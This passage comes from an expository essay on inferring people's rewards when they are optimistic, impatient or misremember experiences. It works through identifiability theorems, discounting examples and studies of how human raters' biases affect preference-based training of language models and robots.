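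where $\theta^*$ and $\tilde\theta$ are the true and inferred reward parameters, $\pi^*$ is the person's policy and $\tilde\pi$ is the learner's model of it. The right-hand side averages the KL divergence over the states that the person visits. The constant $c$ is larger when behaviour responds more sharply to the reward. Because the left-hand side is squared, the divergence has to fall to a quarter to halve the guaranteed error.

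Ordinary situations can break the condition. In one of their examples, going up lets the person choose the larger of two rewards, $\theta$ and $10-\theta$. Going up is the best choice only when $\theta$ is below 4 or above 6, so it becomes less attractive and then more attractive as $\theta$ rises.

Even when the condition holds, the guarantee can be too weak to be useful. The optimistic student meets the condition if the learner considers only values of submitting between 5 and 15. The KL divergence is 0.128 and $c$ is about 0.0027, so the formula guarantees an error below 9.8. But the true value is 10, so the range already limits the error to 5.

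Hong and colleagues also bounded the KL divergence that an illusion of control can cause. The bound is the error in the person's beliefs about transitions multiplied by $2|A|R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward. In their gridworld, with five actions, a reward of 3 and a $\gamma$ of 0.98, this factor is 75,000.

Their simulations are more reassuring than these numbers. In the gridworld, people could walk past lava to a distant goal or settle for a nearer, smaller reward, and 30% of moves went astray. Some simulated people underestimated how often this happens, as people with an illusion of control usually do, and so preferred the distant goal. Others were short-sighted and preferred the nearer reward. The learner assumed neither bias, and its error in the inferred reward grew gradually as the bias grew. These tests covered only one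 unknown reward at a time, which leaves few ways for an inference to go wrong.

### When the shape of discounting matters

For impatience, the designer may be able to choose a model that errs in a harmless direction. *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions* (Moore, Nofshin and colleagues, 2025) simulates an app that reminds people to do their physical therapy when a more immediate reward, such as television, tempts them. The simulated people discount hyperbolically, and each reminder makes them more patient for one step. The app is given their rewards and has to decide when to intervene.

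Moore and colleagues asked whether the app could model people as exponential discounters instead, with $\gamma = 1/(1+k)$. This exponential curve matches the hyperbola over the first step of delay and falls faster afterwards, so the app always treats people as at least as impatient as they are. Under some simplifying assumptions, they proved that the app then sends every reminder that is needed, though it also sends some that aren't.

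Suppose $k$ is 1, so that $\gamma$ is 0.5, and therapy is worth 1 but is three steps away. If television is worth 0.4 and available at once, the person values therapy at only $1/4$ and chooses television. The app estimates therapy's value to the person at $0.5^3$, or 0.125, and correctly sends a reminder. With a $\gamma$ of 0.9, it would have estimated 0.73 and sent no reminder. If television is one step away instead, the person values it at 0.2 and chooses therapy without help. The app still estimates therapy's value at 0.125, so it sends an unnecessary reminder.

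When the app had correct information about how people's actions would change their situation, a hyperbolic model of discounting worked as well as a perfect model. When it had to learn this from experience, an exponential model worked better, although the hyperbolic model predicted people's values more accurately. The app with the hyperbolic model made few mistakes about people, but more of them led to missed reminders. It also needed several orders of magnitude more computation.

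This convenient approximation would be a poor choice for inferring rewards. Suppose a learner doesn't know what therapy is worth and sees the person choose it over television one step away. With the correct hyperbola, the learner correctly infers that therapy is worth more than 0.8, but with a $\gamma$ of 0.5, it infers that therapy is worth more than 1.6. An app that underestimates patience does little harm by sending an extra reminder, but a learner that underestimates patience overestimates how much people want distant rewards.

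Moore and colleagues assumed that the app knows $k$, for instance from a questionnaire, and left out preference reversals. In *Delta Matters*, Akagi and Kurashima studied people with quasi-hyperbolic discounting, whose actions do depart from their plans.

### Two biases at once

Nearly all these experiments gave each simulated person a single bias. In the one exception, Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who were both short-sighted and extremal. The machine lost 37% of the achievable improvement over random behaviour when it assumed a $\beta$ of 1, 11% when it fitted $\beta$, and 5% when it modelled both biases correctly. The last two figures are too uncertain to tell apart.

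Biases can also cancel, and then correcting only one of them makes the estimate worse. Suppose the optimistic student, who overrates both chances of submitting by half, also discounts the next morning by 0.6 instead of 0.9. The apparent advantage of working is $0.6 \times 0.45 \times 10 - 2$, or 0.7, the same as for a student with neither bias. A learner that ignores both biases infers that submitting is worth 10, which is correct. One that corrects only the optimism infers 6.7, and one that corrects only the impatience infers 15. Modelling one bias correctly is therefore safe only if the learner has some evidence that the others are weak.

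### Real demonstrators

As of October 2026, there had been only a few small tests with real demonstrators. The study by Reddy and colleagues had 12 Lunar Lander players, the study by Hong and colleagues had ten participants, and the study by Ghosal and colleagues had seven. None of these studies measured how strong any of the four biases was in the participants.

The ten players in Hong and colleagues' study tended to crash because they didn't allow for gravity. The researchers trained a network to imitate the players, then gave the learner a model that mixed this network with a near-optimal player. The learner inferred the landing site more accurately as the network's share of the mix grew. This is weak evidence that better psychology leads to better inference, because the model improved by copying more of the behaviour that generated the data. A researcher trying to improve a formula for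 optimism can't copy the right answer in this way.

In Ghosal and colleagues' study, seven people gave demonstrations with slippery controls and compared pairs of routes. Fitting $\beta$ improved what the learner inferred from the demonstrations but made little difference for the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly.

More recent work still uses artificial demonstrators. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, infer which objects a driver attends to. They use real traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo, but the drivers they study are trained programs.

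Ghosal and colleagues avoided the problem of unknown rewards by telling people which rewards to pursue. This works well for studying clumsy controls or a poor sense of gravity, but less well for optimism, which depends on how much a person wants an outcome. Someone told that red squares are worth four points may have no reason to be optimistic about reaching one.

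## What behaviour alone cannot reveal about biased people

In their main experiment, Chan and colleagues gave the learner only 64 candidate reward functions. If a learner allows any reward function, many of the candidates will lead to exactly the same behaviour. Unlimited data can't separate these, even if the learner knows exactly how the person plans. In Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility proof, the learner lacked that knowledge.

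### Rewards that leave behaviour unchanged

Suppose a student can spend an evening either writing a short paper or sleeping. If the student writes the paper, they choose the next day whether to submit it or shelve it. Here are two possible reward functions, for a discount factor of 0.9.

| | Reward function A | Reward function B |
|---|---|---|
| Sleeping | 0 | 0 |
| Writing | −4 | 5 |
| Submitting | 5 | −5 |
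| Shelving | 0 | −10 |
| Advantage of writing over sleeping | $-4 + 0.9 \times 5 = 0.5$ | $5 - 0.9 \times 5 = 0.5$ |
| Advantage of submitting over shelving | 5 | 5 |

Under A, the student dislikes writing and is glad to submit. Under B, the student loves writing and dreads having a finished paper to deal with. Boltzmann probabilities depend only on the differences between options, so with a $\beta$ of 1 the student behaves the same way in both cases, writing on 62% of such evenings and submitting 99% of finished papers.

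Researchers call the change from A to B potential shaping. It assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to each state and replaces the reward by

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\Phi$ is 10 for having a finished paper and 0 otherwise. Writing the paper gains 9, and whatever the student then does with it loses 10, which discounts to a loss of 9 the evening before.

Behaviour also reveals only the average reward of an action with an uncertain result. Suppose a journal accepts half of all papers. Submitting is worth 5 on average whether acceptance and rejection are worth 10 and 0, 5 and 5, or 0 and 10. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call changes that preserve this average S′-redistribution, after the symbol for the next state. They proved that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination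 of potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number turns one into the other.

Confusing A with B is therefore harmless if the machine acts in the same environment with the same discount factor, but it can do harm if either changes. Suppose a free edit would raise the chance of acceptance to 80%. A machine that had inferred a reward of 5 for either result would have no reason to make the edit, and one that had inferred 10 for rejection would avoid it. No standard model guarantees the right policy after such a change, even if it describes the person correctly.

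### Which wrong models are harmless

Skalse and Abate then asked which errors in the model of the person are harmless. Their learner has unlimited data and picks a reward function that would produce the observed behaviour if the learner's model were right. An error is harmless if the chosen reward function always has the same optimal policies as the true one or, by a stricter standard, always ranks all policies in the same order.

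| Learner's assumption | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect planning | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any other pattern of mistakes, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best one most often | A wrong $\beta$ |
| Maximum causal entropy (the person also values keeping their choices random) | No simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

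Boltzmann rationality is thus a much safer assumption than perfect planning. But biases often violate the condition in the table, as when an optimist usually takes a 60% chance of 10, worth 6 on average, over a certain 7.

None of these assumptions works if the learner has the wrong discount factor. Suppose reward function A is true, but the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.9 when the student's is 0.5. For the student, writing is worse than sleeping by 1.5, since $-4 + 0.5 \times 5 = -1.5$, so the student sleeps on 82% of evenings. The learner correctly infers from the student's other choice that submitting is worth 5 more than shelving. To match the student's rate of sleeping, it then has to infer that writing has a reward of $-6$, since $-6 + 0.9 \times 5 = -1.5$. An assistant that plans with a discount factor of 0.9 would recommend writing if it had the true reward of $-4$, but with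 the inferred reward it recommends sleep.

The theorem behind this example covers every model of behaviour that potential shaping leaves unchanged, in any environment where actions affect what happens next. A similar theorem covers wrong transition probabilities, so it applies to optimism and the illusion of control, which both distort those probabilities.

In 2022 Skalse and Abate presumed that a small error in the discount factor would have a small effect. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they concluded that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function, by their measure. That measure removes the effects of shaping, redistribution and scale, and is zero only if two reward functions rank all policies identically. They object to using the numerical difference between the inferred and true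 rewards, as Hong and colleagues did. Multiplying every reward by 100 makes that difference huge without changing which policies are best, while two sets of tiny rewards with opposite signs are numerically close but lead to opposite policies.

The example of the student's paper shows how. If $\Phi$ is 1,000 instead of 10, writing is worth 896, submitting −995 and shelving −1,000. Writing still beats sleeping by 0.5 at a discount factor of 0.9, but loses by 9.45 at 0.91. If these are the true rewards and the learner assumes 0.91, it will infer rewards that favour writing at that discount factor, even though the true rewards strongly favour sleeping there. But hardly anyone has such large wants that cancel so exactly, and a learner whose prior makes them improbable is at less risk than the worst case suggests.

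### The gym membership

The obvious way to handle impatience is to give the learner the person's real discount function. In another 2024 paper, on non-exponential discounting, Skalse and Abate examined what behaviour would then reveal. In their example, a person can buy a gym membership, for a reward of −1, or go home. A member can exercise, for a reward of −16 followed one step later by a reward of 30, or go home without exercising. Going home has a reward of 0, and a reward at delay $t$ has the weight $1/(1+t)$.

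At the start, buying the membership and exercising is worth

$$-1 - \frac{16}{2} + \frac{30}{3} = +1$$

Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth

$$-16 + \frac{30}{2} = -1$$

so the person would now rather go home. Since only exponential discounting excludes such reversals, as Strotz proved, it is no longer obvious what planning well means. Skalse and Abate define three policies. A resolute person keeps to the plan that looked best at the start, and so buys the membership and exercises. A naive person buys it and then goes home, and a sophisticated person, foreseeing this, doesn't buy.

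With exponential discounting, all three policies are optimal. Each policy has a noisy version, in which the person chooses actions with Boltzmann probabilities based on the values that a person following that policy would give them. With a $\beta$ of 1, the gym example works out as follows.

| Model | Value of buying | Value of exercising, for a member | Chance of buying | Chance that a member exercises |
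|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-resolute | 1 | 2 | 73% | 88% |
| Boltzmann-naive | 1 | −1 | 73% | 27% |
| Boltzmann-sophisticated | −1 | −1 | 27% | 27% |

The resolute person values exercise at 2 because they still judge it from the start, where it is worth $-16/2 + 30/3$.

The models require an episodic environment, which always ends within a fixed number of steps. Without an end, a plan could have infinite value, because the weights $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$ add up to infinity. A resolute person may act differently in the same state at different times. Offered 2 at once or 3 a step later, they take the 2 if the offer comes at the start. If it comes two steps in, they wait for the 3, because from the start those rewards are worth $2/3$ and $3/4$. A sophisticated person may foresee being indifferent between two actions tomorrow and still care today which one they will take. The model assumes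 that they will pick either with equal probability.

### Why the inferred reward may not determine the right policy

Skalse and Abate proved a version of potential shaping for the naive and sophisticated models. In any episodic environment, two reward functions produce the same behaviour exactly when switching from one to the other changes the values of all actions in each state by the same amount. This amount can differ between states, and any choice of amounts is possible, because one can work backwards from the last step, adjusting the rewards to fit. They could not extend the proof to the resolute model. In that model, the values depend on time but the reward function cannot, so a suitable adjustment may not exist.

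In the gym example, we can add 20 to the reward for buying and subtract 40 from the reward for whatever a member does next. The 40 comes one step later and has a weight of 1/2, so the changes cancel.

| | Original rewards | Altered rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Going home at the start | 0 | 0 |
| Buying | −1 | 19 |
| Exercising | −16 | −56 |
| Going home as a member | 0 | −40 |
| Benefit of exercise | 30 | 30 |
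| Buying and exercising, with weight $1/(1+t)$ | 1 | 1 |
| Buying and exercising, with weight $0.9^t$ | 8.9 | −7.1 |

All three types of people behave the same way under either column. But suppose an assistant is designed to help the person act more patiently and plans with a constant discount factor of 0.9. It will recommend joining and exercising if the learner has inferred the original rewards, and staying away if the learner has inferred the altered ones.

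Two theorems generalise the example. Both concern a person with one discount function and a machine that computes a policy using a different one, and both hold for any of the three models and any values of $\beta$.

1. If the two functions differ at any delay that can occur with the given number of states, there is an episodic environment in which every reward function has a misleading twin. The twin produces the same behaviour in the person but a different policy in the machine.
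2. If the functions differ in the weight they give to the first step of delay, every reward function has such a twin in every episodic environment where actions affect the chance of reaching some state before the end.

The gym meets the second condition because the first-step weights are 0.5 and 0.9. In both cases there is also a twin that changes the optimal policy for an exponential planner, provided the planner's discounting differs from the person's in the same way.

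The theorems guarantee that a misleading reward function exists, but not that a learner will choose it. A sensible prior would rule out someone who gets 19 units of pleasure from signing a gym contract and loses 40 by walking out of the building, because such a person is hard to imagine. A machine that plans exactly as the person does would also avoid the difficulty, but it would copy the person's reversals, so an assistant to a naive person would keep buying memberships that nobody uses. To correct someone's impatience, the designer has to assume something about the rewards that behaviour alone doesn't reveal.

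### Users who misread their results

These theorems assume that people know how the world works. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, October 2026) instead considers users who learn from experience but misperceive it. A user repeatedly chooses between options that succeed or fail with unknown probabilities. On each round, the user draws a plausible success rate for every option from their current beliefs and takes the option with the highest draw. An observer sees the choices but not the results.

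Suppose a user mistakes half of all failures for successes. An option that succeeds 20% of the time then seems to succeed 60% of the time ($0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5$), and one that succeeds 60% of the time seems to succeed 80% of the time. An unbiased user with the same initial beliefs, whose options really succeed 60% and 80% of the time, is exactly as likely as the biased user to make any given sequence of choices. An observer who doesn't know how often the options succeed therefore can't tell the two users apart, however many choices they make. In simulations, programs that tried to identify the biased user from up to 800 choices were right half the time, no better than guessing. A simulated observer that saw the real results could tell the users apart.

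Confirmation bias works differently, because the user overlooks more failures the surer they are of an option, and so can stay with an inferior one forever. After 1,000 simulated rounds, biased users had lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones. Biechy and colleagues proved that an observer can expose this bias by deliberately making the favoured option fail, if the user is initially confident enough in it. A biased user keeps choosing the option after an unbiased one would have given it up. In simulations, separating the two almost completely took 16 rounds when users had to stay with the option and 27 when they could switch.

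Forced failures do not help detect every bias. A user who overlooks half of their successes but sees every failure correctly reacts to a forced failure just as an unbiased user does. It is still unknown whether observation alone could reveal confirmation bias, and which interventions would expose a user who mistakes a fixed share of failures for successes.

Biechy and colleagues did not test people. They warn that 16 failures in a row would drive real users away, and say that fabricating results should be strictly prohibited. They would allow tests only when little is at stake and the user consents and can verify the evidence.

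### People who are still learning

Inexperience also leads to bad choices, but these become rarer with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, published in May 2026, first considers people whose average loss per choice, compared with always taking the best option, shrinks towards zero. An observer who assumes the person's latest choice is their favourite does almost as well as the person. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss is at most 1 more than the upper limit on the person's total loss.

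Someone who watches only thrillers may dislike everything else or may enjoy all genres equally, and it is impossible to infer which from their behaviour alone. A recommender system would have no basis for choosing what to offer this person when the thrillers run out.

People who keep making Boltzmann errors after they have learned are more informative. Suppose someone settles into watching thrillers on 60% of evenings, comedies on 30% and documentaries on 10%, and $\beta$ is known to be 1. A thriller is then worth $\ln 2$, or 0.69, more than a comedy, and a comedy is worth $\ln 3$, or 1.10, more than a documentary. The observer's average error shrinks over time if the person's own estimates approach the truth, which rules out lasting biases. Someone who always learns more from pleasant surprises than from unpleasant ones ends up with inflated estimates, and the observer would recover those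 instead of the true values.

### Evidence that breaks the tie

If a learner can't distinguish two explanations by observing more behaviour, it needs a different kind of evidence. Four kinds are available, and each works for some of the biases.

| Evidence | Optimism | Illusion of control | Peak-end rule | Hyperbolic discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied environments | Weak | Change who acts | Change the length or order of the same moments | Postpone both rewards equally |
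| Tasks with known rewards | Overpays for gambles | Overpays when acting personally | Chooses against their own moment-by-moment ratings | Puts off costs more than planned |
| Stated beliefs | Compare stated chances with results | Ask about the same gamble with and without the person's involvement | No help | Compare planned and actual choices, which exposes naive people |
| Commitment choices | No help | No help | No help | Exposes sophisticated people |

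Varied environments narrow down the rewards as well. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a proof of this by Cao and colleagues for people who plan well apart from noise. If a second journal accepts 80% of papers, submitting there is worth 8 on average to a student who values acceptance at 10 and rejection at 0, but only 2 to one with the opposite values. In the gym example, starting the membership a step later is enough to tell the two sets of rewards apart. A Boltzmann-naive person with the original rewards then buys it 76% of the time, while one with the altered rewards almost always does. Such evidence is weakest for optimism, because inflated odds can look like a larger reward in every environment.

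Known rewards, such as bets for money, remove that ambiguity, unless the person also enjoys gambling. Knowing even one reward can resolve much of it. For example, if we know that going home is worth 0 to a gym member, we can rule out the altered rewards, which put it at −40. For the peak-end rule, ratings people make during an experience can serve as the known rewards, as they did in the cold-water experiment.

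Asking people what they believe is easier, but it would not have exposed duration neglect in the cold-water experiment. The answers can also mislead when people don't act on them, as with the forecasts for the computer tutorial.

Commitment choices matter most for people whose other behaviour doesn't reveal their impatience. A sophisticated person who never joins a gym looks like someone who doesn't care about fitness. Suppose the gym offers a membership with a penalty for skipping exercise that is so large that any member is sure to exercise. The plan is worth +1 to the sophisticated person, who would accept the penalty and pay up to 1 extra for it. Someone who values the benefit of exercise at 10 instead of 30 would value the same plan at about −5.7 and refuse. A naive person would pay nothing extra for the penalty, because they already expect to exercise. Refusing to pay for commitment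 is therefore no evidence of consistent preferences, and the learner has to check whether the person uses an ordinary membership.

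## The same biases in people who rate instead of demonstrate

Someone considering a gym membership is deciding about their own future, whereas the people whose judgements shape today's language models usually compare two model outputs, such as two answers to the same question. They don't have to live with the consequences of either, so their biases enter at different points.

Developers first fine-tune a language model on examples of good answers. Raters then compare pairs of its answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score. Finally, the developers train the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. For robots, raters compare short clips of behaviour. In both cases the usual assumption is that a rater prefers option $A$ to option $B$ with probability

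$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta[r(A) - r(B)]}}$$

This is the Boltzmann formula for two options. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If raters prefer $A$ three times out of four and $\beta$ is 1, the two scores end up differing by $\ln 3$, or about 1.10.

Impatience affects raters less than demonstrators, because a rater who watches two ten-second clips isn't waiting for either reward. It can still affect how a rater compares two pieces of advice when one recommends spending now. The peak-end rule may matter more, because raters usually judge a clip or conversation after it has finished. Optimism and the illusion of control distort forecasts, so they affect a rating only if the rater thinks about what could have happened or what will happen next.

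### Judging the outcome or the decision

Most reward learners assume that people prefer the clip with the higher partial return, the sum of the rewards inside it. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) asked whether raters do this. In a grid where every step gives a reward of $-1$ until the robot reaches its goal, a clip of two steps towards the goal and a clip of two steps away from it both have a partial return of $-2$. A rater who followed this rule would be equally likely to choose either.

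Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. When nothing is random,

$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big[\text{partial return} + V^*(\text{end})\big]$$

where $V^*$ is the value of a position if the agent behaves perfectly from there on. The two steps towards the goal have a regret of 0 and the two steps away have a regret of 4, so with a $\beta$ of 1 a rater prefers the first clip 98% of the time.

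The two rules can also rank a pair of clips in opposite orders. In one of their examples, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and stops just before the crash, while the other shows a car that was about to crash escaping with a scrape. If the scrape has a reward of $-1$ and the crash $-100$, the partial returns are 0 and $-1$, which favours the car that is about to crash. The regrets are 100 and 0, which favours the car that escapes. When chance is involved, regret compares the expected value of the action with that of the best one, so a rater can rate buying a lottery ticket poorly even if the clip shows it winning.

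To find out which rule people follow, Knox and colleagues taught online workers to drive a delivery van around a grid, with the rewards explained as dollars. After they removed people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. The average log loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These correspond to typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the answers people actually gave. Regret therefore describes people's answers better, but neither rule predicts single answers well, partly because people could also answer "same".

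Both rules led to near-optimal driving when the learner had enough comparisons, but the regret rule needed fewer. The workers knew the rewards and had practised the task, so they could recognise good driving, whereas raters often know less about what they are judging.

This result makes the peak-end rule harder to detect in ratings. A rater who thinks ahead gives extra weight to the end of a clip, because the final position determines what can follow. Fitting peak-end weights to such comparisons would therefore misclassify foresight as a memory bias.

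When a rater compares two answers to the same prompt and the conversation ends there, regret and partial return predict the same choices. Their predictions differ when the conversation continues and the rater has to imagine the rest of it. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that the main method for training language models on comparisons can be derived from either rule, so a developer can use it without committing to one account of how raters choose.

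### What raters expect of the agent

Regret assumes that the rater imagines perfect behaviour after the clip ends. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, replace this with whatever behaviour $b$ the rater expects from the agent. Leaving out discounting, the logistic formula then compares the sums of

$$A_b(s,a) = Q_b(s,a) - V_b(s)$$

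over the steps of each clip. $Q_b(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ and then behaving as the rater expects, and $V_b(s)$ is the value of behaving that way from the start.

Suppose an agent can take a safe route worth 0 or a risky route where it gains 10 if it steers well and loses 10 if it doesn't. A rater who expects the agent to steer well nine times out of ten values the risky route at 8 and prefers it. If the trained agent steers well only four times out of ten, the risky route is worth $-2$, and training on the rater's preference has led the agent to choose the worse route.

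Raters could also misjudge control or be too optimistic, although neither bias would quite fit its usual definition, because the rater is judging the agent's prospects and not their own. The direction of the error may differ too. Buehler and colleagues found that students underestimated how long a computer tutorial would take them but overestimated how long it would take another person. A designer therefore shouldn't assume that raters overrate the agent.

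Dandekar and colleagues simulated both kinds of error in a small grid with a goal and two cliffs. The agent moved at random some fraction of the time, and the simulated rater's assumption about that fraction could be right or wrong. The table gives the average return after training.

| Rater assumes | Agent never moves randomly | 10% of the time | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% random moves | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
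| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

In three of the four columns, the correct assumption gave the best result. In this grid, too little confidence in the agent did more harm than too much. Treating a flawless agent as unreliable lowered the result by 4.4 to 6.2 points, while treating an unreliable agent as flawless lowered it by at most 1.1 points. The latter mistake even improved the result when the true rate was 10%.

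They also tested whether real raters' beliefs affect their preferences. Participants compared pairs of clips from a driving simulator. In each pair, one car drove faster and the other more cautiously, both legally. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw no video. People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving ($p = 0.015$). In a random pairing of one person from each of these two groups, the one who saw the crash gives the more cautious answers about two thirds of the time, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from the control group.

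The analysis covered 46 people per group and only the answers they were extremely confident about. The videos could have changed which answers people felt confident about, so this filter may have affected the comparison. The crash may also have reminded people of the dangers of driving in general. Even so, the experiment illustrates a risk for reward inference. The researchers assigned the videos at random, yet a learner that ignored beliefs would conclude that people in the crash group cared more about safety.

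Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters what the agent can currently do. They add that the examples must be representative, since a developer could otherwise steer the ratings by hiding the agent's failures.

### Memory in ratings of clips and conversations

Direct tests of the peak-end rule or duration neglect in the ratings used to train AI systems are hard to find, at least among machine-learning preprints. Neither of the experiments on clips could have detected duration neglect, because both compared clips of equal length.

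Comparing clips of equal length can also hide whether each step carries a constant reward or penalty. This matters because a robot that loses 1 per step should hurry to its goal, while one that gains 1 per step should never reach it. As Knox and colleagues point out, raters who go by partial return give the same answers in both cases, because the constant cancels when the clips are equally long. Clips of different lengths would reveal the constant, but only if raters take length into account. If they judge by the average moment, they would rate a dull minute the same as a dull hour, and the learner would infer that wasting time carries no penalty.

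Conversations provide some indirect evidence. *User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation* (2021) reports that the average rating of individual turns matched outside raters' scores for whole dialogues reasonably well, but not the participants' own scores. The outside raters could reread the dialogue, while the participants had to remember what they had heard. Later turns also had more effect on the overall score. *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2022) likewise reports that a successful suggestion in the final turn counted for more than earlier ones. This may have little to do with memory, since someone looking for a restaurant has reason to care most about whether they find one.

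*Enjoy Your Talk* (2026) cites Gooding and Grefenstette for the claim that early turns disproportionately influence how good an interaction seems. Beginnings and endings could both matter. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) points to psychological research in which first and last impressions each carry extra weight, with the last counting more when people judge immediately. A developer who used the peak-end formula would not account for beginnings.

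Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, tested an idea inspired by the peak-end rule using 876 occasions when people stopped a robot arm to correct it. One model assumed that the robot's behaviour had seemed to get steadily worse until the person stepped in. Another assumed that it had seemed to improve to a peak and then deteriorate. The steady-decline model predicted the moment of intervention better, with an average error of 0.94 seconds against 1.11 in the tests used to choose between model versions. This is weak evidence about the peak-end rule, which concerns how people judge a finished experience, not when they interrupt one in progress.

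Some researchers have taken precautions against the peak-end effect without measuring it. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) showed raters the two clips side by side, partly to weaken any such effect. Developers could also ask for a rating of each turn. *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022) found that outside raters agreed with users more closely about single turns than about whole sessions.

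Researchers could easily adapt the cold-water experiment by taking a conversation that ends badly and adding an exchange that is still unhelpful, but less so. If raters prefer the longer version even though they know the conversation ends there, they are not judging it by the sum of its moments.

### Giving suspect comparisons less weight

Horter and colleagues try to reduce the effect of bias without a model of each one. They ask a language model to act as a judge and estimate the probability $D$ that a rater's chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. Each comparison then gets its own rationality parameter,

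$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the level of suspicion at which $\beta$ falls to one half, and $k$ sets how sharply it falls. In their larger experiment, $k$ was 30 and $\theta$ was 0.4. A comparison with a $D$ of 0.2 therefore has a $\beta$ of 0.998, and one with a $D$ of 0.6 has a $\beta$ of 0.002. When training begins, the trusted comparison moves the scores about 400 times as strongly as the suspect one.

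The experiment used a dataset of multiple-choice questions covering 29 biases. Horter and colleagues paired the least biased answer to each question with the most biased one. They simulated the raters rather than recruiting people, and had them prefer the biased answer three times out of four. They also varied that ratio.

| Biased to unbiased preferences | Unbiased answers after training with $\beta = 1$ | With adjusted $\beta$ |
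|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 to 1 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 to 1 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before any of this training, the language model gave the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time. Other fixed values of $\beta$ did as badly as 1 because, under the logistic formula, if three quarters of the comparisons favour the biased answer, its score ends up higher by $\ln 3/\beta$. Changing $\beta$ changes the size of this gap but never its direction, so fitting one noise parameter can't help.

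The adjusted $\beta$ works because some simulated raters chose the unbiased answer and the judge could often tell which ones had. If every rater had made the same mistake, lowering $\beta$ would only have slowed the learning of that mistake. The method discards suspect evidence that a model of the bias could use to infer what the person wants.

The adjusted method therefore depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. The judge picked the more biased answer in 82.2% of pairs. For the 21 biases where it was right more than 85% of the time, the share of unbiased answers was over 80 percentage points higher with the adjusted method than with the fixed one. For the four where it was right less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. Horter and colleagues also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the biases that the judge usually got wrong, and reversed its verdicts on those.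 A developer might not be able to do this, because with real comparisons nobody would know in advance which bias to look for.

A smaller dataset has 205 questions covering eight biases: anchoring, the base rate fallacy, the conjunction fallacy, the gambler's fallacy, insensitivity to sample size, overconfidence, the regression fallacy and the sunk cost fallacy. None is among the four discussed here, though overconfidence comes close. The adjusted method gave 49.2% unbiased answers, compared with 9% to 10% for fixed values. But the test had only 21 questions, and the gain of 8.3 points over the untrained model was not statistically significant. When the judge considered only whether the question invited bias, and not which answer the rater chose, the share of unbiased answers fell to 9.4%.

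The larger experiment's main result is an average over 29 biases, so it doesn't show how well the method would work for any of the four. Any judge that sees only text would find some of them hard to detect. If a rater prefers a conversation with a pleasant ending, the judge can't tell from the transcript whether the rater forgot the dull middle or didn't mind it.

### The objection from paternalism

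Raters might reasonably object if a machine discounts their answers because another machine has labeled them as biased. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret answers only in situations where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. They also argue that a language model doesn't face the time pressure that makes mental shortcuts useful to people, so it doesn't need to inherit them.

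The reply is convincing for some errors. Many people think a woman who studied philosophy and cares about social justice is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Most people would presumably want the error corrected once they saw why.

The case for automatic adjustment is less convincing for the four biases. There is no correct answer to how much someone should care about next year, or whether a gentler ending is worth an extra minute of pain. Psychologists still disagree about how optimistic people are. A judge trained to recognise impatience as a bias could dismiss the ratings of people who need the money now. It would be more respectful to return a suspect comparison to the rater with an explanation, and to count it in full if they stand by it. This would cost more than an automatic adjustment,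 but would also produce evidence about whether the judge was right.

### Raters whose judgement shifts during the work

Even a rater with sound judgement may judge differently after hours of distressing material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under sustained strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and approval.

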